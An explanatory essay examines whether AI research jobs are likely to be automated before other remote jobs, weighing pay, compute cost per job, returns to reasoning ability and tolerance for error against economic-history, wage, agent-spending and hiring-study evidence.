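# Why AI research jobs may be automated early: pay, returns to ability and tolerance for error

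## What is the argument that AI research will be automated early?

AI research, including engineering, is the work of designing, building, training and testing AI systems. People do nearly all of it on a computer, which makes it a remote job, meaning one that a person can do entirely through a computer and an internet connection. Software could in principle take over any remote job completely, since none requires a body. AI models already write code and grade results for the people who build them. Writers on AI and the economy disagree about which remote jobs will be automated first.

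Some people expect AI research to be among the first jobs automated. Researchers are expensive, so even a costly AI replacement might pay for itself. Research rewards raw reasoning ability, which AI may acquire before more ordinary office skills. And research can succeed even if most attempts fail, so an AI that is often wrong could still be useful. Others think a researcher's job takes as wide a set of skills as any other, and they expect AI to automate a great deal of ordinary work before it can do everything a researcher does.

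Both camps are talking about agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks over many steps by using tools such as a code editor or a browser. An agent might read a bug report, find the faulty file, change it, run the tests and try again if they fail. Each step uses inference compute, which is the computing power used to run a trained model rather than to train it. An agent that reasons for longer or makes more attempts uses more inference compute and costs more to run.

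### What the claim covers

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. It defines AI research and development (R&D) as scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems, and distinguishes it from fields such as materials science and drug discovery. The paper describes two kinds of role. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas get computing power. Research engineers write code, fix bugs, assemble datasets and monitor experiments to keep them from crashing. Almost none of this needs a laboratory bench, whereas a medical scientist has to handle toxic materials and prepare tissue samples. The workshop's definition also includes manufacturing better chips, which requires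 physical work, so the claim about early automation applies only to the software side.

The word "automation" is ambiguous. AI automates a task when it does one piece of a job without a person, and automates the whole job when it does every piece. Toner and colleagues use "automated AI R&D" more loosely, for any use of AI that speeds the work up. One machine learning researcher at their workshop said that models could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours, but he was talking about well-chosen tasks, which someone still has to select.

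Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) splits AI research into more than sixty tasks. It is modelled on O\*NET, a database of about a thousand American occupations and the tasks in them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, rates each task from 0 to 5. At 0, AI adds nothing; at 3, it does large chunks of the task under close human direction; and at 5, it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. The ratings are the staff's own judgement, and they call them quite subjective. A score of 4 on every task would transform a researcher's day, but a human would still supervise and approve everything. New tasks may also appear and others may lapse. For example, AI systems that have other ways of communicating might never need to write a memo of key takeaways.

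The gap between doing a job's tasks and replacing the worker also appears well outside research. GDPval, a test that OpenAI built with the help of hundreds of experts, measures AI on realistic tasks from many occupations. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, since replaced by stronger models, matched industry experts on it, yet Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes the economic effects at that point as muted. Evidence that AI can do researchers' tasks therefore does not by itself show that it can replace researchers, and the same is true for accountants, paralegals and the other occupations in the comparison.

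Finally, the claim is about the order in which jobs are automated, whereas forecasts about AI research are usually about dates. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) did not expect full automation that year but thought a model might train its own successor from start to finish within a year or two, at least as a proof of concept with models behind the leading ones. Whether he is right has no bearing on which jobs are automated first. A forecast that AI will replace paralegals in 2027 and AI researchers in 2028 is inconsistent with the claim, while one that puts AI researchers in 2045 and paralegals in 2055 is consistent with it. The claim also covers only remote jobs. Nursing will probably be automated late whether or not the claim is true, so automating AI research before nursing would be little evidence for it.

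### The last job to go?

An older, opposing intuition is that AI developers should be the last people to lose their jobs, because AI development is the tool for automating everything else. Once AI can do it unaided, every remaining job should follow. *AI development as the first fully-automated job*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, opens with its writer admitting that this once seemed obvious.

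The claim that AI research will be automated last assumes that the remaining jobs will be automated without delay once AI research is. Suppose AI takes over AI research in some year and needs *d* more years to take over the jobs that are left. AI research ties for last place only if *d* is zero; if *d* is five, it is automated five years before the last of those jobs. Even if AI research is the tool for automating the rest, *d* could be more than zero.

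The LessWrong post gives reasons to think the delay could be long. Current methods need a lot of data, and data from other fields may be slow to collect, even for an AI. The AI may also need help from people in those fields, some of whom will stall because they fear for their jobs. AI developers, however, accept that risk and automate whatever they can, and they know their own field best.

That argument is a few paragraphs of reasoning, with no measurements. But Toner and colleagues describe much the same mechanism, which they call the problem of "last-mile" data. A model may need large amounts of task-specific data to do well at a particular real-world task. The leading AI companies can easily collect data on how AI research gets done but would struggle to collect it on most other work. They could conceivably automate all of their own research and still lack the data to put the resulting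 systems to work elsewhere.

Participants at the workshop disagreed about how likely this is. Some found it self-evident that an AI good enough for AI research would be good at much else. Others expected every new field to require expensive data-gathering and adaptation. Much of the dispute depends on sample efficiency, meaning how little data a system needs to learn a new task. If the AI systems that automate AI research can learn new work from a few examples, *d* shrinks and the old intuition is nearly right. The dispute also depends on how far other fields need slow rounds of trial and error in the real world, which an AI can't skip however capable it is.

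Even a long delay would only mean that AI research is automated before the jobs that have not yet been automated at that point. By then, human developers using AI may have automated many other jobs.

### Three premises

In Epoch AI's 2025 article *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue against the idea that AI will "first automate science, then automate everything else". They object that ordinary labour is worth far more in total than research. They also argue that research takes much more than abstract reasoning, so AI able to do all of it would already have taken over many routine jobs.

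Only the skills objection is directly about which jobs will be automated first. In the LessWrong discussion under *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Barnett restated the article's main thesis as the claim that automating R&D alone would add significantly less output than automating labour broadly. That could be true even if AI research jobs were among the first to be automated. The article is also about R&D in general, and its most detailed example is the medical scientist, whose job is a poor guide to AI research, which people do on a computer.

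People who expect AI research to be automated early can accept that laboratory science will be slow to automate, and even that most of AI's economic value will come from ordinary work. Their argument rests on three premises about how AI research differs from other remote jobs.

The argument rests partly on cost. If agents need a great deal of inference compute to do skilled work, the first AI workers will be expensive to run and scarce, so their owners will use them to replace the highest-paid people. As a hypothetical example, if an agent that can do a skilled remote job costs $150,000 a year to run, replacing an administrator paid $70,000 loses $80,000 a year, while replacing a researcher paid $500,000 saves $350,000. If there were only enough computing power for a few thousand agents, they would all go to the best-paid jobs.

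This argument assumes that the agent can do both jobs about equally well and at about the same running cost. It also assumes that the agent stays expensive to run for long enough to matter. The cost of running a model of a given ability tends to fall quickly, and at $5,000 a year, replacing either worker would save money. Quantitative traders, who use mathematical models to buy and sell securities, also earn very large salaries, so by this reasoning their jobs should be automated just as early as those of AI researchers.

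Another premise is that AI may become slightly better than people at abstract reasoning while it is still clumsy at the wider range of things that office workers do on a computer. Such a system would be worth most in jobs with high returns to cognitive ability, where a given increase in reasoning ability raises output a lot. Research looks like one of them. A researcher two standard deviations above the average colleague in ability (ahead of roughly 98 in 100, if ability follows a bell curve) might be vastly more productive. By contrast, the cleverest architects probably don't produce many times what an average one does, though much of their work could also be done remotely.

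The argument assumes that AI will become good at reasoning before it masters other skills, that the returns to reasoning in research are as steep as they look, and that extra reasoning ability can make up for missing skills. The third assumption is the weakest, because a brilliant theorist who cannot keep track of a project for a month or work with the company's software cannot do a researcher's job, however good their ideas are.

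The remaining premise is that AI will sometimes do brilliant work before it is reliable, where reliability means the share of attempts that succeed without a serious error. Research is arguably a strong-link problem, meaning that the result depends on the best attempt and bad attempts do little harm. Surgery is a weak-link problem, where the result depends on the worst part and one slip can spoil the operation. An AI that is erratic but sometimes excellent would therefore suit research long before it suited surgery. Surgery isn't a remote job, so remote work that tolerates few errors is a more relevant comparison.

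This argument holds only if failures do little harm and somebody can tell which attempt succeeded. AI research doesn't automatically meet either condition. Testing an idea often means running an experiment, which uses scarce computing power, so a bad idea that takes a week of computing to rule out does some harm.

Pay affects where companies use an AI that already works. The other two premises, about returns to ability and tolerance for error, concern what AI can do, and they support early automation of tasks more directly than early automation of jobs. If an AI reasons very well but lacks other skills the job needs, people still have to do those parts of the job. If only one in twenty of its ideas is good, people have to find that one, unless AI can also do the checking. The premises about pay and error also depend on each other. When one attempt in twenty succeeds, each success costs as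 much as twenty attempts, so trial and error on that scale makes sense mainly where a success is worth a lot.

These premises imply only that, "all else equal", a remote job with higher pay, steeper returns to reasoning and more tolerance for error should be automated sooner. Real jobs always differ in other ways too, and the premises alone don't establish whether these advantages outweigh, for instance, the difficulty of judging which experiments are worth running. They make AI research a plausible candidate for early automation but don't determine exactly where it falls in the order.

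Two other reasons to expect early automation are that AI research is lightly regulated and that AI companies know the work firsthand and hold private records of how their own staff do it. *Why is AI progress so much more apparent in coding* (2025) goes much further about the companies, claiming that everyone serious about winning the AI race is trying to automate AI research, and that other work matters to them for now mainly as a way to raise or earn money.

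## Does high pay put a job first in line for automation?

A high salary gives an employer a reason to automate a job, but which job is automated first also depends on how much computing power an AI needs to do each one and what it costs to check the AI's work. The example of the $150,000 agent that could replace either an administrator or a researcher assumed that the agent would cost the same to run in either job. In practice, these costs probably differ a great deal between jobs.

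### Savings per job and savings per unit of compute

Suppose a company can rent as much AI as it wants at the going price. Let *w* be the yearly cost of employing a person, *c* the yearly cost of running an AI that does the whole job equally well, and *v* the yearly cost of checking the AI's work. Automating the job saves money when

*w* > *c* + *v*

A claims clerk at an insurance company might cost $70,000 a year. If the AI costs $40,000 to run and a supervisor's time reviewing its decisions costs $20,000, replacing the clerk saves the company $10,000. If the reviewing costs $35,000, the company would lose $5,000, so it keeps the clerk. This comparison determines whether a job is worth automating, but not which job to automate first. A company with unlimited AI can replace a clerk and a researcher on the same day, even if it saves far more on the researcher.

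When AI is scarce, a company with limited computing power has to choose which jobs to automate first. It does best by ranking jobs by the money automation saves per unit of compute, which is (*w* − *v*)/*q*, where *q* is the number of units the AI needs to do the job for a year. The table gives a hypothetical case and leaves out the cost of checking for now.

| | Researcher | Claims clerk |
|---|---|---|
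| Salary | $1,000,000 | $70,000 |
| Compute needed for a year's work | 50 units | 2 units |
| Salary saved per unit | $20,000 | $35,000 |
| Gain or loss if a unit costs $30,000 | loses $500,000 | saves $10,000 |
| Gain or loss if a unit costs $10,000 | saves $500,000 | saves $50,000 |

The clerk is replaced first, even though the researcher earns 14 times as much. A company with 100 units of compute could replace two researchers and save $2 million, or 50 clerks and save $3.5 million. It is easy to get this wrong because, as the last row shows, replacing the researcher saves ten times as much as replacing the clerk at $10,000 a unit. But it also uses 25 times as much compute.

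The order is the same if nobody rations compute and it gets cheaper. If a unit costs *p*, then *c* equals *p* times *q*, and automating saves money once *p* drops below (*w* − *v*)/*q*, the same quantity as before. As the price falls, the clerk's job becomes worth automating at $35,000 a unit and the researcher's at $20,000. If the price halves every year, the researcher's job outlasts the clerk's by less than ten months. Under strict rationing, the researcher's job is safe until the company has run out of clerks to replace, which could take much longer.

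The cost of checking the AI's work can reverse this order. If reviewing its claims decisions costs more than $30,000 for each clerk it replaces, the clerk's saving per unit falls below the researcher's $20,000, and the researcher ranks ahead of the clerk. But research needs checking too, and if a colleague on the same $1,000,000 salary spends a quarter of the year reviewing the AI's results, the researcher's saving per unit drops to $15,000.

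### When the best-paid job does go first

If we ignore checking, the better-paid job is automated first whenever the ratio of the two salaries is larger than the ratio of the compute the two jobs need. The researcher earns about 14 times as much as the clerk, so the researcher's job is automated first if the AI needs less than about 14 times as much compute for research as for claims, which here means 28 units or fewer. If both jobs need the same amount of compute, as in the $150,000 example, the better-paid one is automated first.

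Well-paid jobs may need more compute. They tend to pay well because few people can do them, and some of what makes them hard for people may also make them hard for AI. A difficult proof or bug can take an agent many long attempts, while a routine insurance claim may take one short attempt. However, difficulty for people is a rough guide at best. Computers could do arithmetic with little compute long before they could recognise a cat, and an agent might need less compute to derive an equation than to settle a disputed repair bill with a garage.

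Nobody yet knows *q* for a whole research job, because no AI does one. Anyone who infers from salaries that researchers will be automated first is therefore assuming that the extra compute their work needs costs little compared with their extra pay, and salaries are no evidence for that.

### Evidence that expensive labour attracts machines

Economic historians have long argued that high wages encourage people to invent and install machines. H. J. Habakkuk compared American and British manufacturers in *American and British Technology in the Nineteenth Century* (1962). Land was plentiful in the United States, so workers could make a good living by farming, and factories had to pay enough to compete. Habakkuk thought these high wages pushed American manufacturers towards labour-saving machinery. Robert Allen made a similar case for Britain in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective*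 (2009). He argued that British wages were high compared with the price of energy and equipment, so it was profitable to develop machines there that would have lost money elsewhere.

Allen estimated the return on buying a spinning jenny, a hand-powered machine that let one person spin many threads at once, using local wages for spinners and the local price of the machine. The return was about 38% a year in England, about 2.5% in France and negative in India. A jenny did the same work in all three places, but it replaced more expensive labour in England. This is the same comparison as *w* > *c* + *v*, applied to a jenny instead of an AI.

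Not all historians accept that English spinners were expensive. Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider collected records of hand spinners' earnings and found that their pay was low and showed little sign of rising before the machines arrived. Even if Allen is right, his example fits poorly with the idea that the best-paid jobs are automated first. Spinners were mostly women and children and were among the worst-paid workers in England, yet machines took over their work well before any of the work lawyers did. Allen compared the same job across countries with different wages, not different jobs within one country.

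*Induced Automation*, by Antoine Dechezleprêtre, David Hémous, Morten Olsen and Carlo Zanella, examines how modern firms that invent automation machinery respond when their customers' wages change, with low-skill and high-skill wages treated separately. The economists identified automation patents among machinery patents, partly by searching for terms such as "robot". Two toolmakers in the same field face different changes in customers' wages if one sells mostly in Germany and the other mostly in Japan. The economists therefore combined data from 41 countries with each firm's mix of markets to estimate the wages its customers paid.

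A 10% rise in low-skill wages went with roughly 20% to 50% more automation patents from the firms, an estimated elasticity of between 2 and 5. Other machinery patents did not respond in the same way, which suggests that the firms were not just inventing more of everything. The study also examined the Hartz reforms, changes to German labour law in the early 2000s that made low-skilled labour cheaper for employers. Foreign firms that depended heavily on German customers cut back on automation inventions compared with firms that did not depend heavily on them.

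Higher wages for skilled workers had no such effect and, if anything, were associated with less automation. This is likely because skilled workers program, run and maintain these machines, so paying them more makes the machines more expensive to own.

In *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (2010), Daron Acemoglu showed that scarce labour encourages new technology if the technology is strongly labour-saving, meaning that it reduces what an additional worker adds to output. If the technology makes an additional worker more valuable, scarcity discourages it, because there are fewer workers to use it. By this logic, the scarcity of AI researchers is an incentive to build an AI that replaces them, but not to build tools that need a researcher to use them.

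The wage evidence supports the claim that high wages encourage automation where machines can do the work, but not the claim that the best-paid jobs are automated first. For two centuries, those machines mostly did manual and routine work, and employers bought them to replace people on modest pay. Once AI can do skilled work, higher wages for skilled workers may well start to encourage automation too, but the patent study covers a period before such AI existed, so it can't show how strong that effect would be.

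### What AI researchers earn

AI researchers' pay varies widely. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) puts postdocs at about $50,000 a year, ordinary researchers at the leading labs at around $1 million, and a few stars at over $30 million. These figures are rough. The lab figure comes from Levels.fyi, a website that collects pay data, and covers only two of OpenAI's pay grades. The figure for stars comes from news reports.

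A postdoc on $50,000 earns less than the claims clerk in the example, so by salary alone the postdoc's job should be automated later. The argument from pay applies to only a few companies. It may still hold, since these companies do much of the most advanced AI research, but "researchers are expensive" is a poor description of the occupation.

Better data exist for earlier years. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers in the United States to confidential census records of their jobs and earnings. Among those in industry, earnings at the top 1% rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021, in 2015 dollars. In universities they rose only from $301,000 to $392,000. Average earnings in industry were far lower, at about $158,000 a year for men and $113,000 for women from 2011 to 2021. The sample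 includes people who publish mainly in AI or a neighbouring field, many of whom never worked at a leading lab, and the data end before the hiring race that followed ChatGPT.

Top researchers' salaries pay for more than research. Epoch AI points out that these researchers know the results of expensive experiments that competitors have not run, and that many manage teams. An AI that did only the research would not replace everything the company was paying for. Their pay may also overstate how much more skilled they are, because companies can pay a very large premium for a small edge.

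At current pay, replacing star researchers would save far more per unit of compute than replacing clerks, which would put the stars first in line. If an AI could do the work of someone paid $30 million for 50 units of compute, the saving would be $600,000 a unit. But only the first few replacements would save about that much. Very few people earn $30 million, and their pay depends on their being rare, so a company that could run copies of one would soon stop paying that much for another.

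### What OpenAI spends on agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has the most detailed figures on how much AI a company gives its researchers. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using over $7,000. Over 250 working days, those amounts come to about $150,000 and $1.75 million a year. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

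Usage has since grown. The median reached $2,400 a day in October, or about $600,000 over a working year, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the top researchers at up to $23,000 a day, which would be $5.75 million a year. A fourfold rise in about two months fits Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

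All of these sums use API prices, which outside developers pay to run OpenAI's models. Running an agent presumably costs OpenAI less. But if the company is short of computing power and could have sold the same capacity to customers, the true cost is the income it gives up, and the API price is a fair measure of that. If the capacity would have stood idle, the figures overstate what the agents cost.

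This spending comes on top of researchers' salaries and has not replaced researchers. OpenAI reported in September that people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system. Over the previous six months, people had also stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

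High pay makes it worthwhile to supplement workers with agents even when the agents can't replace them. Suppose a researcher's salary roughly equals the value of their work to the company. Then $150,000 of agents pays for itself if it raises a million-dollar researcher's output by 15%. A $70,000 clerk with the same agents would have to do more than three times as much work as before. If the agents cost $600,000, October's median, the researcher's output would have to rise by 60%, which is a lot but not absurd. The clerk would have to do more than nine times as much work. The argument from pay therefore explains who gets the most expensive help much better than it predicts who loses their job.

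The October figures also give a rough idea of what an agent's workday costs. The Rundown AI reports that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. Dividing the median spending of $2,400 by 5.7 gives about $420 per agent workday, or $105,000 per working year. The true average is probably higher, because a minority of heavy users raise average spending well above the median. At $105,000 a year, a full-time agent costs more than the clerk's salary and about a tenth of the researcher's. If one agent workday could replace one human workday in either job, researchers would clearly be automated first. But OpenAI was running 5.7 agent workdays per researcher each day and still needed the researcher, while an agent that processes claims could probably use a smaller and cheaper model.

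OpenAI also asked 101 people how they valued agents compared with colleagues. The median respondent would hypothetically have traded 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the most advanced agents. A team of ten people paid $1 million each costs $10 million a year, while six of them with $600,000 of agents each would cost $9.6 million. So if respondents meant what they said, the agents were worth roughly their list price. But respondents didn't have to deliver a project without the colleagues they gave up. They could also think agents were worth four colleagues out of ten without thinking agents could replace the other six.

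### Is computing power scarce enough to ration?

High pay puts a job first in line for automation only if AI agents stay expensive or scarce. Otherwise companies can automate every job that AI can do, and the order in which jobs are automated depends only on when AI becomes able to do them.

There is decent evidence that compute is scarce inside AI companies. OpenAI describes it as a "gating factor" for research that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. On August 7, 2026, after early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI restricted where researchers could run it. In the following week, compute for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training workloads that the company analysed. Compute for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. Researchers evidently had other work waiting for the chips. But the compute moved from one kind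 of AI research to another, so this doesn't show that buyers would pay more to use the same chips for research than for ordinary office work.

Scarce compute also makes AI research more expensive to automate. A research agent needs inference compute to come up with an idea and then more compute to test it, whereas a claims agent has no experiments to run. Epoch AI notes that the leading labs can run only a limited number of experiments. Human researchers run experiments too, so only the compute for any extra experiments the AI needs counts towards *q*. If the AI had worse judgement and needed enough extra experiments to add 25 units to the 50 in the example, the saving per unit would drop from $20,000 to about $13,300 for the same result.

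Agents do not seem to be so scarce at OpenAI that only the best-paid staff get them. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found that nearly everyone at the company used Codex, its agent for coding and other computer work. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, use grew 56-fold in research, 32-fold in customer support, 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in legal between November 2025 and June 2026. Research grew most, as the pay argument would suggest, but customer support grew faster than engineering or legal, where staff generally earn more. These are growth rates, and a department that started from almost nothing can grow many times over while still using little. Still, this pattern would be unlikely if the company were handing out agents strictly by salary.

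OpenAI is also an unusual example of rationing because it makes the models itself. An insurer that wants agents for its claims department buys them at the API price. It doesn't have to choose between automating clerks and automating AI researchers, because it probably employs few or no AI researchers. Across the economy, prices ration compute. The insurer and the AI lab are in effect bidding for the same chips, and whichever gains more per unit of compute can afford to pay more. Jobs are then ranked by savings per unit of compute again, but across companies.

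### Research is a small part of the wage bill

In an article for Epoch AI on broad automation, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett start from wages and reach a very different conclusion. They argue that automating ordinary labour would create the most economic value, because the economy spends the most on it in total. They estimate that employers spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour for explicit R&D, and AI research is only a part of R&D.

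Erdil and Barnett support this with figures on growth. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes about 0.2 percentage points of yearly productivity growth from 1988 to 2022 to privately funded R&D. Adding publicly funded R&D brings the total to around 0.4 points, about a fifth of the roughly 1.9% yearly growth in labour productivity. Erdil and Barnett also estimate that a given percentage increase in labour raises output about five times as much as the same percentage increase in R&D. They acknowledge that the data may understate R&D. But even on the generous assumption that research drives all growth in total factor productivity (the part that extra workers and equipment don't explain), R&D would be about half as important as labour.

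All of this is good evidence about where most of the money will be, but weaker evidence about which jobs will be automated first. A wage bill is the number of workers multiplied by their average pay, but a company deciding where to use its next unit of compute only needs to know how much that unit will save. If replacing researchers saved $40,000 per unit of compute and replacing clerks saved $35,000, the first units would go to research, even if there were a thousand times as many clerks. With so few researchers to replace, AI would soon fill the research jobs, and the rest of the compute would go to replacing clerks.

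The size of the wage bill matters more when it costs a lot to prepare an AI for a particular job. If it took $5 billion of data collection and training to make agents good enough at either AI research or insurance claims work, replacing 5,000 researchers at a saving of $500,000 each would recover the investment in two years. Replacing a million claims clerks at a saving of $50,000 each would recover it in about five weeks, so a developer that could prepare for only one job would choose the clerks. But if one general model can learn both jobs with little extra training, the cost of preparation hardly affects which is automated first. Preparation may also cost less for AI research, since the labs already have data on how people do it and would have to collect data on claims work.

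Erdil and Barnett's other objection is that most of the benefit of an invention goes to people outside the company that paid for it, such as customers and imitators. A company that can't keep the gains from its R&D has less reason to use AI for research.

A leading AI lab may keep more of the gain from its research than most companies do. It can use a better training method in its own next model without publishing it. As Epoch AI points out, ChatGPT serves almost a billion people with a handful of models, so one researcher's improvement can reach all those users at once. Using the census data, Akcigit and colleagues found that researchers who permanently left universities for industry published 65% fewer papers a year and obtained 530% more patents, though from a low base. Anyone can build on a published paper, whereas a patent lets a company charge for an idea or keep rivals from using it.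 The study covers all of industry up to 2021, so it doesn't measure how much a particular lab keeps today. Competition probably passes a good part of the gain on to users through lower prices.

A simpler reply is that the salary already accounts for leakage, however large it is. A lab that pays a researcher $1 million presumably expects to get at least that much back for itself, after customers and rivals have taken their share. Automating the job saves the lab the same $1 million whether the rest of the world gains nothing from the research or $100 million, so it would be a mistake to count leakage again as a reason not to automate. Leakage can explain why companies spend less on research than would be best for society, but not why they would automate a million-dollar research job later than a million-dollar sales job.

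It does matter, however, if a lab uses AI to do more research instead of saving on salaries. A researcher's salary is then a good guide to the value of only the first few AI researchers added. Epoch AI describes a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty in which researchers search for ideas independently, like people picking apples from the same tree. Each additional researcher of the same quality finds less, and their value drops exponentially. Real researchers can coordinate and don't all think alike, so the drop may be slower. But at some point the lab would earn more by selling another unit of compute to customers than by running one more AI researcher, and some of those customers will use it for other work, such as processing insurance claims.

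## How much more does a more able researcher produce?

A few researchers produce far more than the rest, and this is the most obvious evidence that research has high returns to cognitive ability. In 1926 Alfred Lotka, an American statistician, counted the papers of chemists and physicists and found that the number of people with *n* papers fell roughly as 1/*n*². For every 100 people with one paper, about 25 had two and about one had ten.

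William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, counted publications at several research laboratories in 1957 and found that some scientists published at least fifty times as fast as others. He suggested that a scientist's publication rate depends on eight skills multiplied together: finding a good problem, making progress on it, noticing a worthwhile result, knowing when to stop, writing well, learning from criticism, submitting the paper and continuing to revise it. Someone 50% better than a colleague at all eight would publish about 25 times as much, since 1.5⁸ is about 25.6.

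If Shockley was right, modest differences in skill can produce huge differences in output. But only some of his eight skills are mainly reasoning. An AI that was 50% better than the colleague at three of the eight and equal at the other five would publish about 3.4 times as much. If it couldn't do one of the eight at all, it would publish nothing unless a person did that part.

Paper counts also reflect things other than skill. Early success brings money, students and better colleagues, which all lead to more papers. The head of a large laboratory may also be listed as an author on papers that other people mostly wrote.

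### How much of the difference is reasoning ability?

*Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity* (Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch, 1990) compares how much workers' output varies in many kinds of job, grouped by how much information a worker has to process. The study adjusts for errors in measuring output, which make workers look more different than they are, and for the narrow range of people who hold a given job, which makes workers look more alike.

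A worker whose output was one standard deviation above average (ahead of roughly 84 in 100 colleagues) produced about 19% more than average in simple jobs, 32% more in jobs of medium complexity and 48% more in complex ones. This supports the claim that complex work such as research has higher returns to ability than routine work. But output varied considerably more in sales than in the other jobs, and persistence or charm may explain that better than reasoning does.

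A wide spread of output doesn't by itself show that reasoning ability causes it. If the relationship between ability and output is a straight line, a worker's expected advantage over the average is

*r* × *s* × *z*

Here *r* is the correlation between ability and job performance, *s* is the standard deviation of output as a share of the average, and *z* is how many standard deviations the worker's ability is above average. If *r* is 0, more able workers produce no more on average than others, however much output varies.

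For decades the standard estimate of *r* was 0.51, from Frank Schmidt and John Hunter's 1998 review, *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods*. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that such estimates were much too high. Their revised figure of 0.31 means that ability accounts for about 10% of the variation in performance instead of 26%.

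The dispute is about a statistical correction. If a company hires only people who score well on a test, its staff all have similar scores, and the link between scores and performance looks weaker than it would among all applicants. Psychologists therefore adjust the correlation upwards. If the company hires the top half of applicants on the test, this correction raises the correlation by 67%. But if it hires by another method that is only moderately related to the test, such as an interview, the right correction is usually below 10%.

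In a follow-up article, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues explained that about 80% of the studies had tested current employees. Most of those employees had been hired without being selected by the test, yet earlier reviewers had applied the large correction to them too. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) gives an even lower estimate of 0.22, using data from this century.

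The table combines these estimates with the 48% spread in complex jobs.

| | Extra output if ability is one standard deviation above average | Extra output if it is two above |
|---|---|---|
| Older estimate (*r* = 0.51) | 24% | 49% |
| Revised estimate (*r* = 0.31) | 15% | 30% |
| Estimate from recent data (*r* = 0.22) | 11% | 21% |
| If ability explained everything (*r* = 1) | 48% | 96% |

In *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, Kulikowski (2023) objected that employers select for ability even when they don't test it, because they look at education and hold interviews that clever people tend to do well in. He also pointed out that ability predicts performance better in complex jobs, whereas the revised estimate combines all jobs.

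Both objections apply strongly to AI research. Almost everyone at a leading lab has got through years of difficult courses and interviews, so colleagues may differ little in ability, and comparing them could understate how much ability matters. The true value of *r* for researchers is probably higher than 0.31. But even if it were 1, someone two standard deviations above average would produce less than twice as much as the average worker, a far smaller gap than Shockley found.

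These results are compatible if research output varies much more than output in the typical complex job. The 48% figure is an average over many occupations, and a standard deviation is a poor summary when a few people produce most of the work. The hiring studies therefore don't rule out very high returns to ability in research.

### Evidence from mathematicians and inventors

In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) followed 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000 in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students with six problems worth seven points each. They matched contestants' scores with records of mathematics doctorates and with publications up to 2015, and controlled for each contestant's country and year.

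Each extra point was associated with 2.6% more mathematics publications and 4.3% more citations. The standard deviation was 11 points, so a contestant one standard deviation above the average would have about a third more publications and 60% more citations. These differences are larger than the hiring studies suggest, even though everyone in the comparison was already exceptionally good at mathematics.

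However, only about 22% of the contestants went on to a doctorate in mathematics, and the figures include everyone who left the field. Some of the difference must arise because high scorers were more likely to become mathematicians, rather than because they produced more once they did.

The gap was far wider for the very best work. Gold medallists who earned a mathematics doctorate were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, as people with doctorates from the top ten programmes. The exact ratio is uncertain because only about nine contestants (0.2%) won one. Still, it suggests that ability matters most for exceptional results, which strengthens the argument about AI research if a few breakthroughs account for most of the progress.

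Output also depended heavily on a contestant's country. Contestants from low-income countries went on to produce 34% fewer publications than contestants from rich countries with the same score, about the same difference as 13 points in the contest. Agarwal and Gaule couldn't determine why, but worse universities and less money for a research career are plausible reasons. Contest problems also differ from research problems, because they have known solutions that a contestant can find in a few hours, and contestants don't have to decide whether they are worth solving.

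In a later study, Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang concluded that Olympiads can help identify future innovators in science and technology. But a high score may partly reflect practice and enthusiasm for mathematics, which also help people become good researchers.

The evidence on inventors is weaker. *Living the American Dream in Finland* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2016) linked Finnish census and patent records to the intelligence tests that the Finnish Defence Forces give recruits. In its preliminary model, education accounted for 81.7% of the explained variation in who became an inventor, and IQ for 16.8%. Clever children tend to stay in education longer, so some of the effect of education may be an effect of intelligence. The study also measured who became an inventor rather than how much each one invented, and career choice isn't relevant to an AI built to do research.

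Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, mention the psychologist Lewis Terman's failure to spot two future Nobel Prize winners. In the 1920s Terman began a study of gifted Californian children, most of whom had an IQ of at least 140. He tested both future winners as boys, one of them Shockley, and turned them down because their scores were too low. Their success shows that an exceptional test score isn't necessary for exceptional research. It is weaker evidence against the test than it may seem, because far more children fall below such a cut-off than above it, and some of them are bound to do well.

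### Why pay exaggerates differences in skill

A small difference in ability can produce a very large difference in income, so the enormous salaries of star researchers don't necessarily mean that they are enormously more productive. The economist Sherwin Rosen explained this "superstar effect" in 1981. It requires that one person's work can reach a large market, and that employers can't make up for lower ability by hiring more people.

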